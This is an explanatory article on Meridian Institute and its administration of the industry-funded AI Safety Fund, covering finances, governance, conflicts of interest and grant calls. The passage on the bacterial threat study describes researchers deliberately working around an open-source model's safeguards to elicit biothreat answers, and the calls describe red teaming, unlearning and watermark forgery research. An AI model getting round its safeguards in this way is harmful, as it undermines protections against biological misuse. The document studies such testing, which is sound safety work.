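# Meridian Institute and its administration of the AI Safety Fund

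## Meridian Institute before the AI Safety Fund

Meridian Institute was a US nonprofit that mediated disputes and ran collaborative projects for governments, foundations and companies. From October 2023 it administered the AI Safety Fund (AISF), which had more than $10 million for research on the safety of advanced AI. Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May that it was winding down because of a financial crisis. It was unrelated to Meridian, a workspace in Cambridge, UK, that received a three-year grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Meridian — Operating Costs* (2024).

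The fund came from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body on AI safety, and several philanthropic donors. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023. Their founding announcement defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Because this definition depends on what models already exist, a model that meets it one year will probably not meet it the next.

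Meridian worked as both a research fund administrator and a fiscal sponsor. A fund administrator holds the money, runs the calls for proposals, signs the grant agreements and follows up on the grants. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and manages money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. Most of what outsiders can know about Meridian's finances comes from its Form 990s, the public tax returns that US nonprofits file each year, which list their income and the grants they made.

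### Founding and early work

Five partners founded Meridian in 1997 in Dillon, a small mountain town in Colorado. According to its *About Meridian*, the organization first worked on conflicts over land, air and water, and later took on climate, food and farming, health, oceans and technology. It kept a second office in Washington, DC. The founding chair of the board was William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who praised the organization for "staying above the fray". Later boards kept the political balance. Leon Panetta, a Democrat and former defense secretary, chaired the board until April 2023, with Christine Todd Whitman, a Republican who had also run the EPA, as vice chair.

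The board mattered because Meridian's product was trust. Its clients paid for someone to run a difficult conversation without taking a side in it.

### How a neutral convener works

The best-documented example is a June 2004 meeting on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a meter. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research, sponsored and convened the meeting in Alexandria, Virginia, and Meridian facilitated it. Government representatives from 25 countries and the European Union attended. The meeting's report, *International Dialogue on Responsible Research and Development of Nanotechnology* (2004), includes the agenda and the guest list.

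Before the meeting, Meridian's staff sent every invitee a questionnaire. Meridian Institute's *Questionnaire Responses and Background Information* collects the answers, which cover each country's research programs, its relevant laws and the invitee's personal views. Under the ground rules, participants spoke in their individual capacity, and the published summary did not attribute most opinions. An official could therefore suggest an idea without committing a ministry to it.

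On the first morning, one person from each country gave a short statement. After lunch, the participants identified the main issues in a facilitated discussion, then split into four groups, one each on the environment, health and safety, social and ethical questions, and developing countries. Each group had a written set of questions. The participants were due to return to the same groups on the second day, but after hearing the first round of reports they preferred to stay together and did a drafting exercise instead.

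The participants mainly disagreed about whether nanotechnology continued older chemistry or broke with it. If it was continuous, existing regulation was probably adequate, which was roughly the position of John Marburger, the US president's science adviser. Others thought that materials with new properties would need new and more flexible rules. The disagreement was not settled, and the report presents both views without endorsing either. The participants did agree that a small preparatory group, drawn from three world regions, would write a plan for further talks and a joint declaration. The group's chair would rotate, and each party would pay its own costs.

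The talks continued after the two-day meeting. *Comment One on A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology* (Rejeski, 2008) lists a preparatory meeting in Brussels in 2005 and a meeting in Japan in 2006. Rejeski had been on the 2004 facilitation team.

Reactions to the guest list differed sharply. A blog post, Soft Machines' *An international dialogue on the responsible development of nanotechnology*, singled out the seniority of the people who came. The ETC Group, a Canadian-based campaign organization that did not attend, looked at who was missing. ETC Group's *26 Governments Tiptoe Toward Global Nano Governance* (2004) objected that only the larger developing countries had taken part, that the talks belonged under the United Nations, and that civil society had to be fully engaged in the debate. It also mocked the attempt to cover four enormous subjects in an hour and three-quarters. (The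 agenda in fact allowed a second session of two hours, the one that the participants dropped.)

The complaint about attendance is hard to dismiss because the participants largely shared it. They asked for industry, civil society and poorer countries to join future rounds. They also noted that some of the absent groups had proposed a moratorium on nanotechnology, which no government at the meeting was considering. A facilitator can treat everyone present fairly and still produce an unbalanced discussion if the invitations leave out some views. The meeting's stated purpose limited it to governments with significant nanotechnology programs.

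Meridian's next project was the Global Dialogue on Nanotechnology and the Poor, which it convened as well as facilitated. The Rockefeller Foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) paid for it. The dialogue opened in January 2005 with a background paper, *Nanotechnology and the Poor*, by the same seven people who had facilitated in Virginia. In it, Barker, Lesnick and colleagues (2005) described possible benefits, such as cheap water purification and solar power, and risks to health and the environment. They wrote that they had no "particular view" of the technology's promise or dangers for developing countries.

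The paper called the conversation urgent. Lesnick told a symposium that Meridian and the Rockefeller Foundation had identified the need for it together (*Global Dialogue on Nanotechnology and the Poor*, 2006). Meridian's role therefore already went beyond chairing other people's meetings, since it had helped to choose the problem, found the money and written the opening document.

The dialogue mostly produced information. As of May 2006, Lesnick listed the paper, an online consultation, a steering group meeting in June 2005, a free daily news service and a second paper, on water. Workshops on water and on commodities were still only planned. The journalist Catherine Brahic had reported in early 2005 that stakeholders would meet that April in Alexandria, Egypt, but Lesnick's list includes no such meeting. Press coverage was favorable, and *Helping the poor*, an editorial on the science news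 site SciDev.Net, called the dialogue an essential step toward public participation. It is much less clear whether the dialogue changed what any laboratory or donor did.

### The Lacuna Fund

Convening is quite different from giving out research money, and Meridian's closest preparation for the AISF was the Lacuna Fund. The fund paid for datasets for training and testing machine-learning models in poorer countries and underserved communities. Meridian and the Rockefeller Foundation had begun by asking machine-learning experts what was holding their work back. According to *Data Helps Stabilize Food Insecurity in Sub-Saharan Africa*, the experts said it was incomplete or inaccurate data, especially in Africa, South Asia and Latin America.

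Lacuna Fund opened in July 2020 with $4 million from four founders: the Rockefeller Foundation, IDRC, the German development agency GIZ and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Google's *Closing data gaps with Lacuna Fund* put the Google.org share at $2.5 million. Four foundations joined in 2021, including the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Google and the McGovern Foundation had therefore already seen Meridian handle a pooled fund when they later backed the AISF.

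A steering committee of five to nine people, on which the funders had seats, set the strategy. Panels of technical experts, one for each subject, advised on what each call for proposals should ask for and selected the proposals. As secretariat and fiscal agent, Meridian ran the calls, paid out the money and dealt with applicants and grantees. For the first calls, Lacuna Fund (2020) listed the needs the expert panel had identified and welcomed other ideas in the same field if they had a clear benefit. Meridian could therefore rely on experts to judge, for example, which crop-disease dataset was worth having. Its own job was to find those experts, guard against conflicts of interest and make payments on time.

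Between 2020 and 2022 the fund committed about $9.4 million to 59 projects, an average of roughly $160,000 each. The most grants went to language technology (21 projects) and to climate and energy (12). In the total committed and the average pace of about $3 million a year, this was reasonable preparation for running a $10 million fund.

The evidence on Meridian's performance comes from *Learning and Evaluation Report* (Chinyamakobvu, Govender and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation by the consultancy Data Innovators. It draws on interviews with 20 grantees, a survey of 21, and conversations with panel members, funders and outside experts. Three-quarters of the interviewed grantees rated the process highly, and all would have recommended the fund. They liked the calls, the webinars for applicants and the help with proposals.

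Satisfaction fell once the grants were awarded. The evaluators found room for improvement at every stage from the announcement of decisions onward. The first payments were handled efficiently, but some grantees waited too long for the second and felt unsupported in the meantime. One described an attentive application process followed by near silence, unfamiliar reporting rules and money that "came quite late". The evaluators also wanted unsuccessful applicants to have better access to the panels' decisions.

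The projects also ran late. By August 2023, grantees had finished 17 of the 59. The evaluators concluded that a one-year grant was too short for many projects, such as those where a team had to wait for a growing season. Meridian granted extensions. Use of the finished datasets is difficult to judge because about 312,000 of some 407,000 downloads were of a single collection of Kenyan languages.

Both the positive and negative findings deserve some caution. Three Meridian employees oversaw the evaluation, and the researchers interviewed and surveyed had received grants, which gave them reason to be favorable. Only a few grantees complained about late payments, but making payments is more clearly the administrator's job than choosing projects, which expert panels can do. The evaluation is dated 22 September 2023, about a month before the AISF was announced.

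### Income, reserves and federal money

Meridian's revenue more than tripled in five years, according to Form 990 data on the *Meridian Institute* page of ProPublica's nonprofit database.

| Year to September | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end | Contributions as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $11.3M | $12.4M | −$0.6M | 0% |
| 2020 | $13.8M | $12.6M | $0.6M | 46% |
| 2021 | $21.4M | $19.3M | $2.7M | 43% |
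| 2022 | $24.1M | $25.2M | $1.5M | 67% |
| 2023 | $33.1M | $31.6M | $3.0M | 81% |
| 2024 | $38.1M | $38.7M | $2.7M | 96% |

The last column looks like a change of business, from selling services to managing gifts and grants. Some of it may be bookkeeping. Foundations had paid for Meridian's projects since the early 2000s, yet the returns for 2011 to 2017 show no contributions at all, so Meridian probably used to report such grants as fees. But the payroll points the same way. Salaries and executive pay took 39% of spending in 2011 and 20% in 2024, which is what one would expect if more of the money was passing through Meridian to other people. (Meridian Prime, an affiliated charity that later had a part in the AISF, has its own tax number and its own entry at Cause IQ.)

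Reserves did not keep up, and net assets of $2.7 million in September 2024 equaled about 25 days of spending. Even that overstates what Meridian could draw on, because donors had restricted some of the money to particular purposes. Impala's *Meridian Institute*, another compilation of nonprofit data, lists restricted net assets of $4.3 million. Unrestricted net assets, which can absorb a loss or cover a bad month, were negative $1.7 million, compared with negative $1.1 million a year earlier.

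Meridian's cash fell from $19.1 million to $14.7 million over the same year. It had $12.0 million in deferred revenue, which is money received for work not yet done, and owed another $4.8 million in bills and accrued costs. Together, these liabilities exceeded its cash, and Meridian had no financial cushion despite its comfortable bank balance.

Meridian's exposure to the federal government lay mostly in future income. The audit summary in ProcurementExpress' *Meridian Institute* gives $1.46 million of federal spending for fiscal 2023, under 5% of all expenses that year. For 2024, Impala puts government grants at "more than 5%" of revenue. Granted AI's *Meridian Institute*, which draws on the government's spending database, lists much larger awards: one of $20.0 million from the Department of Agriculture and four from the US Agency for International Development worth $9.7 million together.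 Those figures are totals for whole awards, and Meridian had spent little of the money. If the government cut the awards, Meridian would lose work it was counting on, and it had no unrestricted reserves to support it until it found other work.

When donors were choosing an administrator in October 2023, the latest return due from Meridian covered the year to September 2022. It showed a loss of $1.2 million and net assets equal to about three weeks of spending. The 2024 figures were not yet available.

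## How the fund was set up, paid for and overseen

On 25 October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund. They also named Chris Meserole, a technology policy specialist from the Brookings Institution, as the first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the fund would support independent researchers around the world at universities, research institutions and startups. Its main purpose was to pay for new evaluations, which test what an AI model can do, and new red-teaming techniques. The companies defined red teaming as structured probing of an AI system for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or "infrastructural threats".

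The companies argued that AI had advanced quickly and that academic research on its safety had to catch up. Earlier in 2023 they had signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems, and they called the fund an important part of keeping that commitment.

The fund's grants could pay for a researcher's time and computing, but finding a vulnerability also requires access to the model, and fixing it requires the company to act on the researcher's report. Meridian also limited grants to research on deployed versions of models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's April 2024 update, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The fund therefore did not help outsiders test a model before its release, when a company can most easily change it or hold it back.

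### The choice of Meridian

The companies named Meridian Institute as administrator in one sentence of their announcement, without giving a reason or mentioning a competition for the role. The Frontier Model Forum's version of the same text, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, includes neither. Meridian's launch notice, which Granted AI reproduces, also gives no reason, though it calls the Forum a "Meridian Partner". Two of the donors already knew Meridian from Lacuna Fund, which probably helped it get chosen.

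The Forum could have run the fund itself, but in October 2023 it was three months old and had only just found a director. It would also have struggled to persuade people that grants from an industry body were independent of the industry. On the other hand, its staff would have been close to the companies whose models the grantees were going to test, which helps with access and with knowing what the companies have already tried. The AI Safety Fund later made much the same argument on its home page, when the Forum was about to take over from Meridian.

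A university host would have brought scientific standing, experience of peer review and an office that routinely handles research grants. But universities were among the main intended applicants, so the host would have had to exclude its own researchers or judge their applications.

An existing AI safety grantmaker could have started fastest, because its staff already knew the field and could judge proposals. But the field was small, so its funders often knew the applicants personally. They also had firm opinions about which risks mattered most, and not every donor or academic shared them.

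A general intermediary such as Meridian has no position in the field and no stake in the results, and it is used to holding several donors' money at once, but it has to rely on reviewers for scientific judgment. OpenAI later accepted a similar arrangement for its contribution to The Alignment Project, a larger fund for independent research on making AI systems behave as people intend. OpenAI says Renaissance Philanthropy, another intermediary, helps administer that grant.

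Using an intermediary was sensible because the fund's credibility depended on some distance from its donors. It is less clear whether Meridian was financially sound enough for the role, since its latest tax return showed a loss and thin reserves.

### Donors and sums

The fund had eight announced donors. Besides the four companies, they were:

- the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which supports charitable uses of AI and data
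- the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard set up with his wife
- Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic

From April 2024 the Forum's pages list Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization that Schmidt founded with his wife Wendy, in place of Schmidt himself.

When the companies announced the fund, the Packard Foundation intended to give but had not yet formally committed any money, according to a footnote in OpenAI's copy of the announcement. The companies also expected further contributions from other partners. Whether or not any came, the Frontier Model Forum's current page on the fund, *AI Safety Fund*, names the same eight donors and still gives the total as "$10 million+".

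The announcement contained no breakdown by donor. Two individual gifts can be traced through tax records and a listing drawn from them.

OpenAI's contribution is the better documented. In its 2024 Form 990, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, OpenAI's nonprofit parent reported a $1,000,000 grant to Meridian Prime Inc. for the "AI Safety Fund". This was the largest of 22 grants totaling $7.6 million. The next largest were $950,000 each to Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley.

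Those two were among 14 grants, totaling $4.9 million, for "superalignment" research, OpenAI's term for work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. In 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit gave almost five times as much through its own research program as through the shared fund. The return covers only the nonprofit and one year, so OpenAI as a whole may have given the fund more than $1 million.

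Cause IQ's *Meridian Prime* lists the other traceable gift, $1,000,000 from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, and gives its purpose as the Forum's safety fund. It also lists $1,000,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away. But that grant was for "general support", and Founders Pledge was not an announced donor, so there is no good reason to count it toward the AISF.

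The two gifts make up at most a fifth of the announced total, and they don't show how the companies and the philanthropists divided the cost. If Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also gave $1 million each, the philanthropists paid for more than half of a fund that the public mostly associated with the companies. If the companies gave much more than that, the fund depended on them more than the long list of donors suggests.

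### Meridian Prime

OpenAI's money went to Meridian Prime, which was legally separate from Meridian Institute. Meridian Prime is a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities that can receive tax-deductible gifts. Holdings' *Meridian Prime Inc*, a compilation of nonprofit data, dates its recognition to May 2022. Cause IQ places it in Dillon, Meridian Institute's home town, and describes it as a subordinate of the Meridian Implementation Fund. It lists the president as Todd Barker, who was lead author on Meridian's 2005 paper on nanotechnology and the poor. According to Charity Navigator's *Meridian Prime Inc*, its mission is to provide "organizational capacity, strategic advice, and collaboration services", which would cover almost anything Meridian did.

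The Forum and Meridian were inconsistent about whether Meridian Institute or Meridian Prime ran the fund. The joint announcement named Meridian Institute, while Meridian's launch notice named Meridian Prime. The April 2024 update called Meridian Prime the fund's independent administrator, but a paragraph later said Meridian Institute administered it. Meridian Prime probably received the money and issued the calls, while people from the wider Meridian group did the work.

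Meridian Prime was in effect a new charity and had handled very little money before this. For the fiscal years 2021 and 2023, Cause IQ lists only a Form 990-N, a short electronic notice that the IRS accepts from charities whose yearly receipts are normally $50,000 or less.

A separate charity keeps research money out of the account used for the parent organization's salaries and rent. It also makes the fund's income and spending easier to follow, because they are not mixed into a much larger set of accounts. Most importantly, if the parent fails, its creditors generally have no claim on assets that belong to another corporation. This protection was worth having because Meridian Institute's unrestricted net assets were below zero. But if both organizations rely on the same staff, the fund still loses its managers when the parent closes.

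For 2024, Impala and Holdings both put Meridian Prime's revenue at $13.1 million. Impala lists an operating budget of $1.9 million, and Holdings lists assets of $13.2 million. The revenue figure is not a reliable measure of the AISF's size. The Founders Pledge grant was for general support, and Impala lists the Rockefeller Foundation and the New Tamarind Foundation among the charity's funders in 2025. Charities also commonly record a firm pledge as revenue when the donor makes it, which can be well before the cash arrives. Only the full tax return could show how much of the $13.1 million was for AI safety research. The figures are consistent with a charity that had raised most of its money and had so far spent little of it.

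### The advisory committee and conflicts of interest

The companies promised that an advisory committee would support Meridian's work. Its members would be independent outside experts, experts from AI companies and people with experience of making grants. The announcement did not specify their names, how many there would be, who would appoint them, or whether they would vote on grants or only give advice.

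The April 2024 update mentions only one task for the committee, advising on further opportunities for grantees to share their work, but the committee may well have done more. A page footer in one of the fund's later calls for proposals carries the title of a different document, a May 2024 draft of "terms of reference" for what looks like technical review. This suggests that by that May Meridian was writing down how reviewers should work.

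According to the joint announcement, the Forum would set up an Advisory Board to guide its strategy. Meridian's notice has almost the same sentence, but with the AI Safety Fund setting up the board. Either Meridian planned a board of its own or someone adapted the sentence carelessly. An outsider could not tell from the two notices who would set the fund's priorities.

In the AI Safety Fund's November request for proposals on cybersecurity, *RFP* (2024), Meridian Prime stated that the fund was "independent of its funders" and that views critical of those funders would not rule out an award. Applicants had to be eligible under the fund's conflict-of-interest policy. The December *RFP* (2024) on AI agents and the *AISF Biosecurity RFP* contain the same promise and condition.

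The promise mattered because the research was about the donors' own products. A team that found a serious flaw in a model from OpenAI or Google would embarrass a company that had paid for the work, and applicants needed some assurance that this was allowed. The conflict-of-interest condition is harder to assess because the calls link to the policy but mention it only as a test for applicants. They do not explain what happened when an adviser's employer had made the model under study, the most obvious conflict in a fund of this kind.

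### Company money and company advisers

The most developed argument against relying on such a fund is *The case for independent AI safety funding*, by the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which raises money for safety researchers at nonprofits and in academia. It argues that AI companies profit from faster development, so they have reason to prefer safety work that also helps their business and to play down catastrophic risks. Researchers outside the companies may be freer to disagree with them or point out irresponsible behavior.

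ARM Fund also argues that companies, even when acting in good faith, tend to favor research that suits their strengths, such as tests of large current models. It cites the AISF's focus on red teaming and dangerous capabilities as an example. It says other subjects then get too little support, including alignment theory and the study of how small models work inside.

ARM Fund was asking for donations, so it had an interest in finding gaps for other funders to fill, but this argument fits the AISF's rules well. The fund required projects to focus on frontier models and their deployed versions (the biosecurity call also allowed applications and specialized biological tools). That left little room for theory or work on small models, and a promise to tolerate critics does not help researchers whose subjects are excluded. The December 2024 call added new subjects, including scalable oversight (ways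 to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check), but ARM Fund had already named that as one of the companies' preferred areas.

The use of company advisers is a more direct worry, because people who worked for AI developers were to help guide research into the weaknesses of their employers' models. They could influence this research without blocking anything. Applicants who hoped for a job at one of these companies, or for special access to its models, might choose a safer research question without being asked.

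These criticisms have reasonable replies. Testing a frontier model takes knowledge that was scarce outside the companies, and an adviser from one of them can point out that a proposed test already exists or would not work. The advisers also only gave advice, while Meridian administered the grants. Pooling the money should have weakened each donor's influence, since a company that wanted to protect itself would have had to do so in front of its competitors and four philanthropic donors. The list of subjects was narrow, but the AISF was never the only source of money. OpenAI's superalignment grants went to other kinds of research, and Schmidt Sciences runs a safety research program.

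Money with no connection to the AI industry is also scarcer than the objection implies. OpenAI provides the access to its models that Schmidt Sciences offers grantees. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next large increase in philanthropic money for AI safety depends on AI companies' stock market listings. Donors whose wealth is invested in those companies gain when the companies' value rises, even though they don't run them.

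These replies seem adequate on company money, provided that an outside body chooses the grants, but they are weaker on company advisers. The advisers' role was harmless if they commented only on broad priorities, but much less so if they ranked proposals to test their own employers' models. The announcement allowed for either. The whole defense also relied on an independent administrator, which the fund lost in 2025 when the Forum took over its management.

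### Was $10 million enough?

Press criticism of the fund was mostly about its size. Gizmodo called $10 million "paltry" and compared it with the billions that Microsoft had put into OpenAI and the $4 billion that Amazon had recently put into Anthropic. Gizmodo also wrongly expected the companies' existing teams to do the research, when the money was for outsiders.

A related criticism is that companies use small grants to look responsible. In UC Riverside (2025), scientists who study developmental psychology and AI made a version of this criticism about a different OpenAI program, which offered $5,000 to $100,000 for research on AI and mental health. They compared those amounts with the US National Institute of Mental Health's median research project grant in 2024, which was $642,918.

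The AISF's individual grants look respectable by that standard. The cybersecurity call planned awards of $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. The comparison is rough, because clinical studies need patients and long follow-up while many tests of AI models need neither. Still, a grant of that size can pay for a serious project.

The fund's total size is harder to defend. At those prices, $10 million would pay for between 16 and 28 projects, before any administrative costs. Stan reports that Redwood Research, a single AI safety nonprofit, was running in 2026 on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). That grant was more than three times the announced size of a fund meant for researchers all over the world.

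Investment in AI companies is arguably the wrong comparison, because most of that money pays for computing and staff to build and sell models, and testing a finished model costs far less. The companies also described the $10 million as initial funding, and a new fund with no record of choosing good projects has reason to start small. These points reasonably defend the sum as a trial. They are weaker support for the companies' claim that the fund was an important part of keeping their promise at the White House, because a share of $10 million was very little money for four companies of this size.

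## How projects were invited, called for and judged

In the fund's first round, announced in April 2024, Meridian made solicited grants, which go to researchers the funder has invited. Later that year it issued three open calls, known as requests for proposals (RFPs).

### The invited round

According to the Frontier Model Forum's April 2024 update, the invited researchers were to develop new ways of measuring what frontier models can do and what risks they pose. Their methods were evaluations, red teaming and benchmarking (giving different models the same tasks and comparing the results). Other researchers could fill in a form to suggest topics or ask how to take part. The update did not explain how Meridian chose whom to invite.

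Meridian promised to publish the awards in July on the fund's website. The Frontier Model Forum's page on the fund lists no news between April 2024 and an update on grantmaking that November, so the recipients' names may have come out four months late, unless they appeared earlier on the fund's own site. Neither the full list of recipients nor the size of any grant could be found.

Two tests of biological risk very probably belong to this round. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* described them in June 2025, and researchers had completed both earlier that year with the fund's support. The open calls closed in late January 2025, which left hardly any time for either project to be funded through them and completed.

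The first was the Virology Capabilities Test, by the biosecurity organization SecureBio. It uses 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images, to test whether a model can help troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, call it their team's flagship project of 2025. They report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in documents about their models, and that the virology test came up throughout a US congressional hearing on biosecurity.

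This is the grantee's own account, and the fund may not have been the project's only supporter. Mueller and Donoughe also say it is still unclear how scores on such tests relate to real-world danger. Even so, having the main AI developers use a grantee's work is about the best result a small research fund could hope for.

### The bacterial threat study

For the other project, the research company Nemesys Insights developed a test of whether AI models could help someone misuse bacteria. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) explain how they built the set of prompts in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*. They wrote some after searching the web, got others from red-teaming exercises and took more from existing tests, which gave them over 7,000 candidates. They then removed duplicates, poor-quality prompts and prompts that an ordinary web search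 could easily answer, which left 1,010.

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the prompts on one open-source model. The team had deliberately worked around some of the model's safeguards to get more answers to study. The model refused only about 8% of the prompts, so the team withheld its name.

Fifteen experts then rated 942 answers. Some of the experts were microbiologists, and others knew about biological defense or the covert operations of terrorists and states. Each expert rated roughly 200 to 400 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public and how readily a user would accept them. For each answer, the team took the median rating on each scale, discarded ratings far from it and recalculated the median.

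On scales from 0 to 10, the answers averaged 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for danger. The model was usually right but left out much of what a user would need. The team's strictest measure counted only answers that scored high on all three scales. With a cautious threshold of 6 on each scale, 10% of the answers counted, and with a threshold of 8, 1% did. The team concluded that the model posed a relatively low biosecurity risk, although it found the low refusal rate worrying.

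The study is a useful first trial, but nobody in it attempted a task with the model's help. It relies on experts' opinions of the answers and on an earlier check that web searches did not easily provide them. The team's looser measure, which counted answers that were either dangerous or both accurate and complete, is also hard to trust. The paper gives the overall share as 47.6% at the cautious threshold, but the shares for the nine categories range from 76% to 94%, which cannot average to 47.6%.

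The researchers had also hoped to analyze a model without safeguards, which their method recommends where possible, but they had no access to one.

### Invitation or open competition

Inviting researchers was quick because Meridian did not have to write a detailed call or sort through many proposals. It announced the round six months after the fund's launch. It could also pick teams with a good record, which matters in biosecurity because a careless grantee might publish something dangerous.

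SecureBio and Nemesys both later won grants in the open competition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That suggests Meridian had invited capable teams, although past grantees also have an advantage when they apply to the same fund again.

The main drawback of invitation is that a good researcher whom Meridian and its advisers had never heard of had little chance of funding. Outsiders also could not compare the winners with the people Meridian had passed over. This is a bigger problem than usual when the companies whose products are under study have paid for the fund. If a funder avoids a critic by never inviting them, outsiders have no rejected proposal to ask about.

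An open call can reach many more people than a funder could invite from its own contacts. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for the first round of The Alignment Project, from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

Open calls take up a lot of applicants' time. Meridian's three calls drew over 100 proposals and led to 11 grants. If each proposal took one person two weeks, applicants spent about four person-years in total, most of it on projects that the fund turned down. The UK institute reduced this work by asking only 101 of its applicants for full applications, and it funded 60 projects. Meridian's calls give a single deadline for proposals and mention no shorter first stage.

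Inviting projects was a reasonable way to run a small first round, especially for a new fund that had to show some results, but it would have been a poor way to spend the whole $10 million.

### What the three calls asked for

| Call | Opened | Closed | Size of grant | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 18 November 2024 | 20 January 2025 | $350,000 to $600,000 | 8 to 10 projects, apparently shared with cybersecurity |
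| Cybersecurity | 18 November 2024 | 20 January 2025 | $350,000 to $600,000 | As above |
| AI agents and synthetic media | 16 December 2024 | 31 January 2025 | Up to $500,000 | None given |

In each call, Meridian gave examples of the research it wanted and said it would consider other relevant topics. Both November calls give a target of 8 to 10 projects, right after a sentence about funding work across the two subjects. If that target covered both subjects together, Meridian was planning to spend between $2.8 million and $6 million in total, and possibly more if the proposals were good.

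Four of the six topics in the AI Safety Fund's biosecurity call were about measuring danger, for example by testing how far a model could act as a research assistant to someone planning misuse. The other two were about reducing it. One was "unlearning", which means removing hazardous knowledge from a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Meridian noted that users could often recover such knowledge with carefully written prompts or a little further training, so it wanted methods that would withstand both.

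A team can only do this kind of work on a model whose weights it can change. In practice that meant open-weight models, which anyone can download, unless a company gave the team special access. The sixth topic was also about open-weight models, and covered safeguards that users could not easily remove.

In the AI Safety Fund's cybersecurity call, Meridian asked for tests of whether models could find and exploit new weaknesses in software, and for forecasts of how AI would change the number of attacks. It also wanted psychologists and behavioral scientists to help test models' skill at phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password or other access. The most detailed request was for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with AI help and without it. An uplift study had to:

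- use participants who represented the relevant backgrounds and levels of skill
- include strong comparison groups, such as people with internet access, other tools or an expert coach
- identify which factors affected success in a cyber operation

The comparison groups are the most important of these. If people with an AI model do better than people with nothing, the model may only have saved them a web search. Adding a group with internet access shows whether the model helps more than the internet alone, and adding a group with a coach shows how the model compares with a good teacher. But each extra group adds to the cost. A study with four groups of 40 needs 160 people with suitable skills, which helps to explain why Meridian was offering up to $600,000.

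The AI Safety Fund's December call was about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Meridian wanted ways to give an agent a secure identity, record who had changed it and notice when it behaved strangely. It also wanted research on scalable oversight, including ways for AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems.

The same call covered synthetic media, meaning images, sound, video and text made by AI. Meridian asked researchers to test the marks that identify it, including watermarks and signed data attached to a file. A project might try to remove a watermark from a video or forge one on a real photograph. This work has little in common with the work on agents, except that both involve proving where something came from, and a separate call would have been clearer.

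These calls went well beyond evaluations and red teaming, which the companies had named as the fund's main purpose in October 2023. The change was sensible, because finding a danger is of limited use if nobody is working to reduce it.

### Who could apply, and on what terms

University laboratories, nonprofits, independent researchers and companies with a social mission could apply. Applicants could be in any country except those under comprehensive US sanctions, according to the eligibility rules copied by fundsforNGOs, a site that lists grants.

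No project could last more than a year. Lacuna Fund's evaluators had told Meridian in September 2023 that one year was too short for many projects. A short limit is easier to justify for the AI Safety Fund, because AI models change so fast that a three-year study may end with findings about a model few people still use. The limit was hardest on uplift studies, because teams must get ethical approval and recruit participants before collecting data.

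The cybersecurity and agent calls kept the fund's restriction to deployed models, even where a company was willing to share an unreleased one. In the November calls, Meridian linked to a newer definition from the Forum, which describes a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A model slightly behind the newest ones could therefore qualify, which helped researchers who needed open weights.

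The biosecurity call was less consistent. Its eligibility rules allowed projects on specialized biological design tools and did not mention deployed versions. But under its scoring criteria, research "must directly apply to frontier AI models and their deployment" in biology. A project that studied only a design tool could be eligible and still fail on relevance.

Applicants had to read a standard grant agreement and confirm that they could sign it. This saves weeks of negotiation after the awards, but a university's lawyers have to check the terms for a project that will probably not get funded.

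Meridian also asked applicants whether it could share strong proposals with other philanthropists. There were many more proposals than grants, so this was an easy way to give good projects a second chance at funding. Applicants who wanted to keep their ideas private could refuse.

### The eight criteria

All three calls used the same eight criteria, with small changes to suit each call's subject. To illustrate how they worked, suppose a university team wants $480,000 for an eleven-month study of whether an AI model helps junior network staff investigate a break-in on a simulated company network. The team will recruit 120 people and give a third of them the model, a third internet search and a third an expert coach.

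| Criterion | What Meridian asked for | How the invented proposal does |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Results that could improve safety measures in practice | Fairly well: employers and developers would learn whether the model helps defenders |
| Feasibility | A clear timeline, milestones and plans for likely problems | Uncertain: 120 suitable people are hard to recruit in time |
| Relevance | A direct link to frontier models, and an account of existing research | Well, if the team names a current model |
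| Peer review | A plan to get and use feedback from other researchers | Well, if outside experts check the design before the study starts |
| Technical qualifications | A record in AI safety and the subject of the call | Weak: the team has run experiments on people but never worked in security |
| Ethics | Safety protocols, informed consent and a plan for sensitive findings | Well: the network is simulated and the task is defensive |
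| Equity | A contribution to equity and diversity among researchers | Fairly well, if the team trains researchers from underserved groups |
| Accessibility | Open-source results, unless openness would cause harm or breach privacy | Uncertain: publishing the tasks could spoil them for later tests |

A weak score on qualifications would not rule a team out. Meridian would consider applicants without a track record if their project was especially well planned and promising, and it suggested adding named advisers with the right experience. This gave newcomers a realistic chance of funding, which they had lacked in the invited round.

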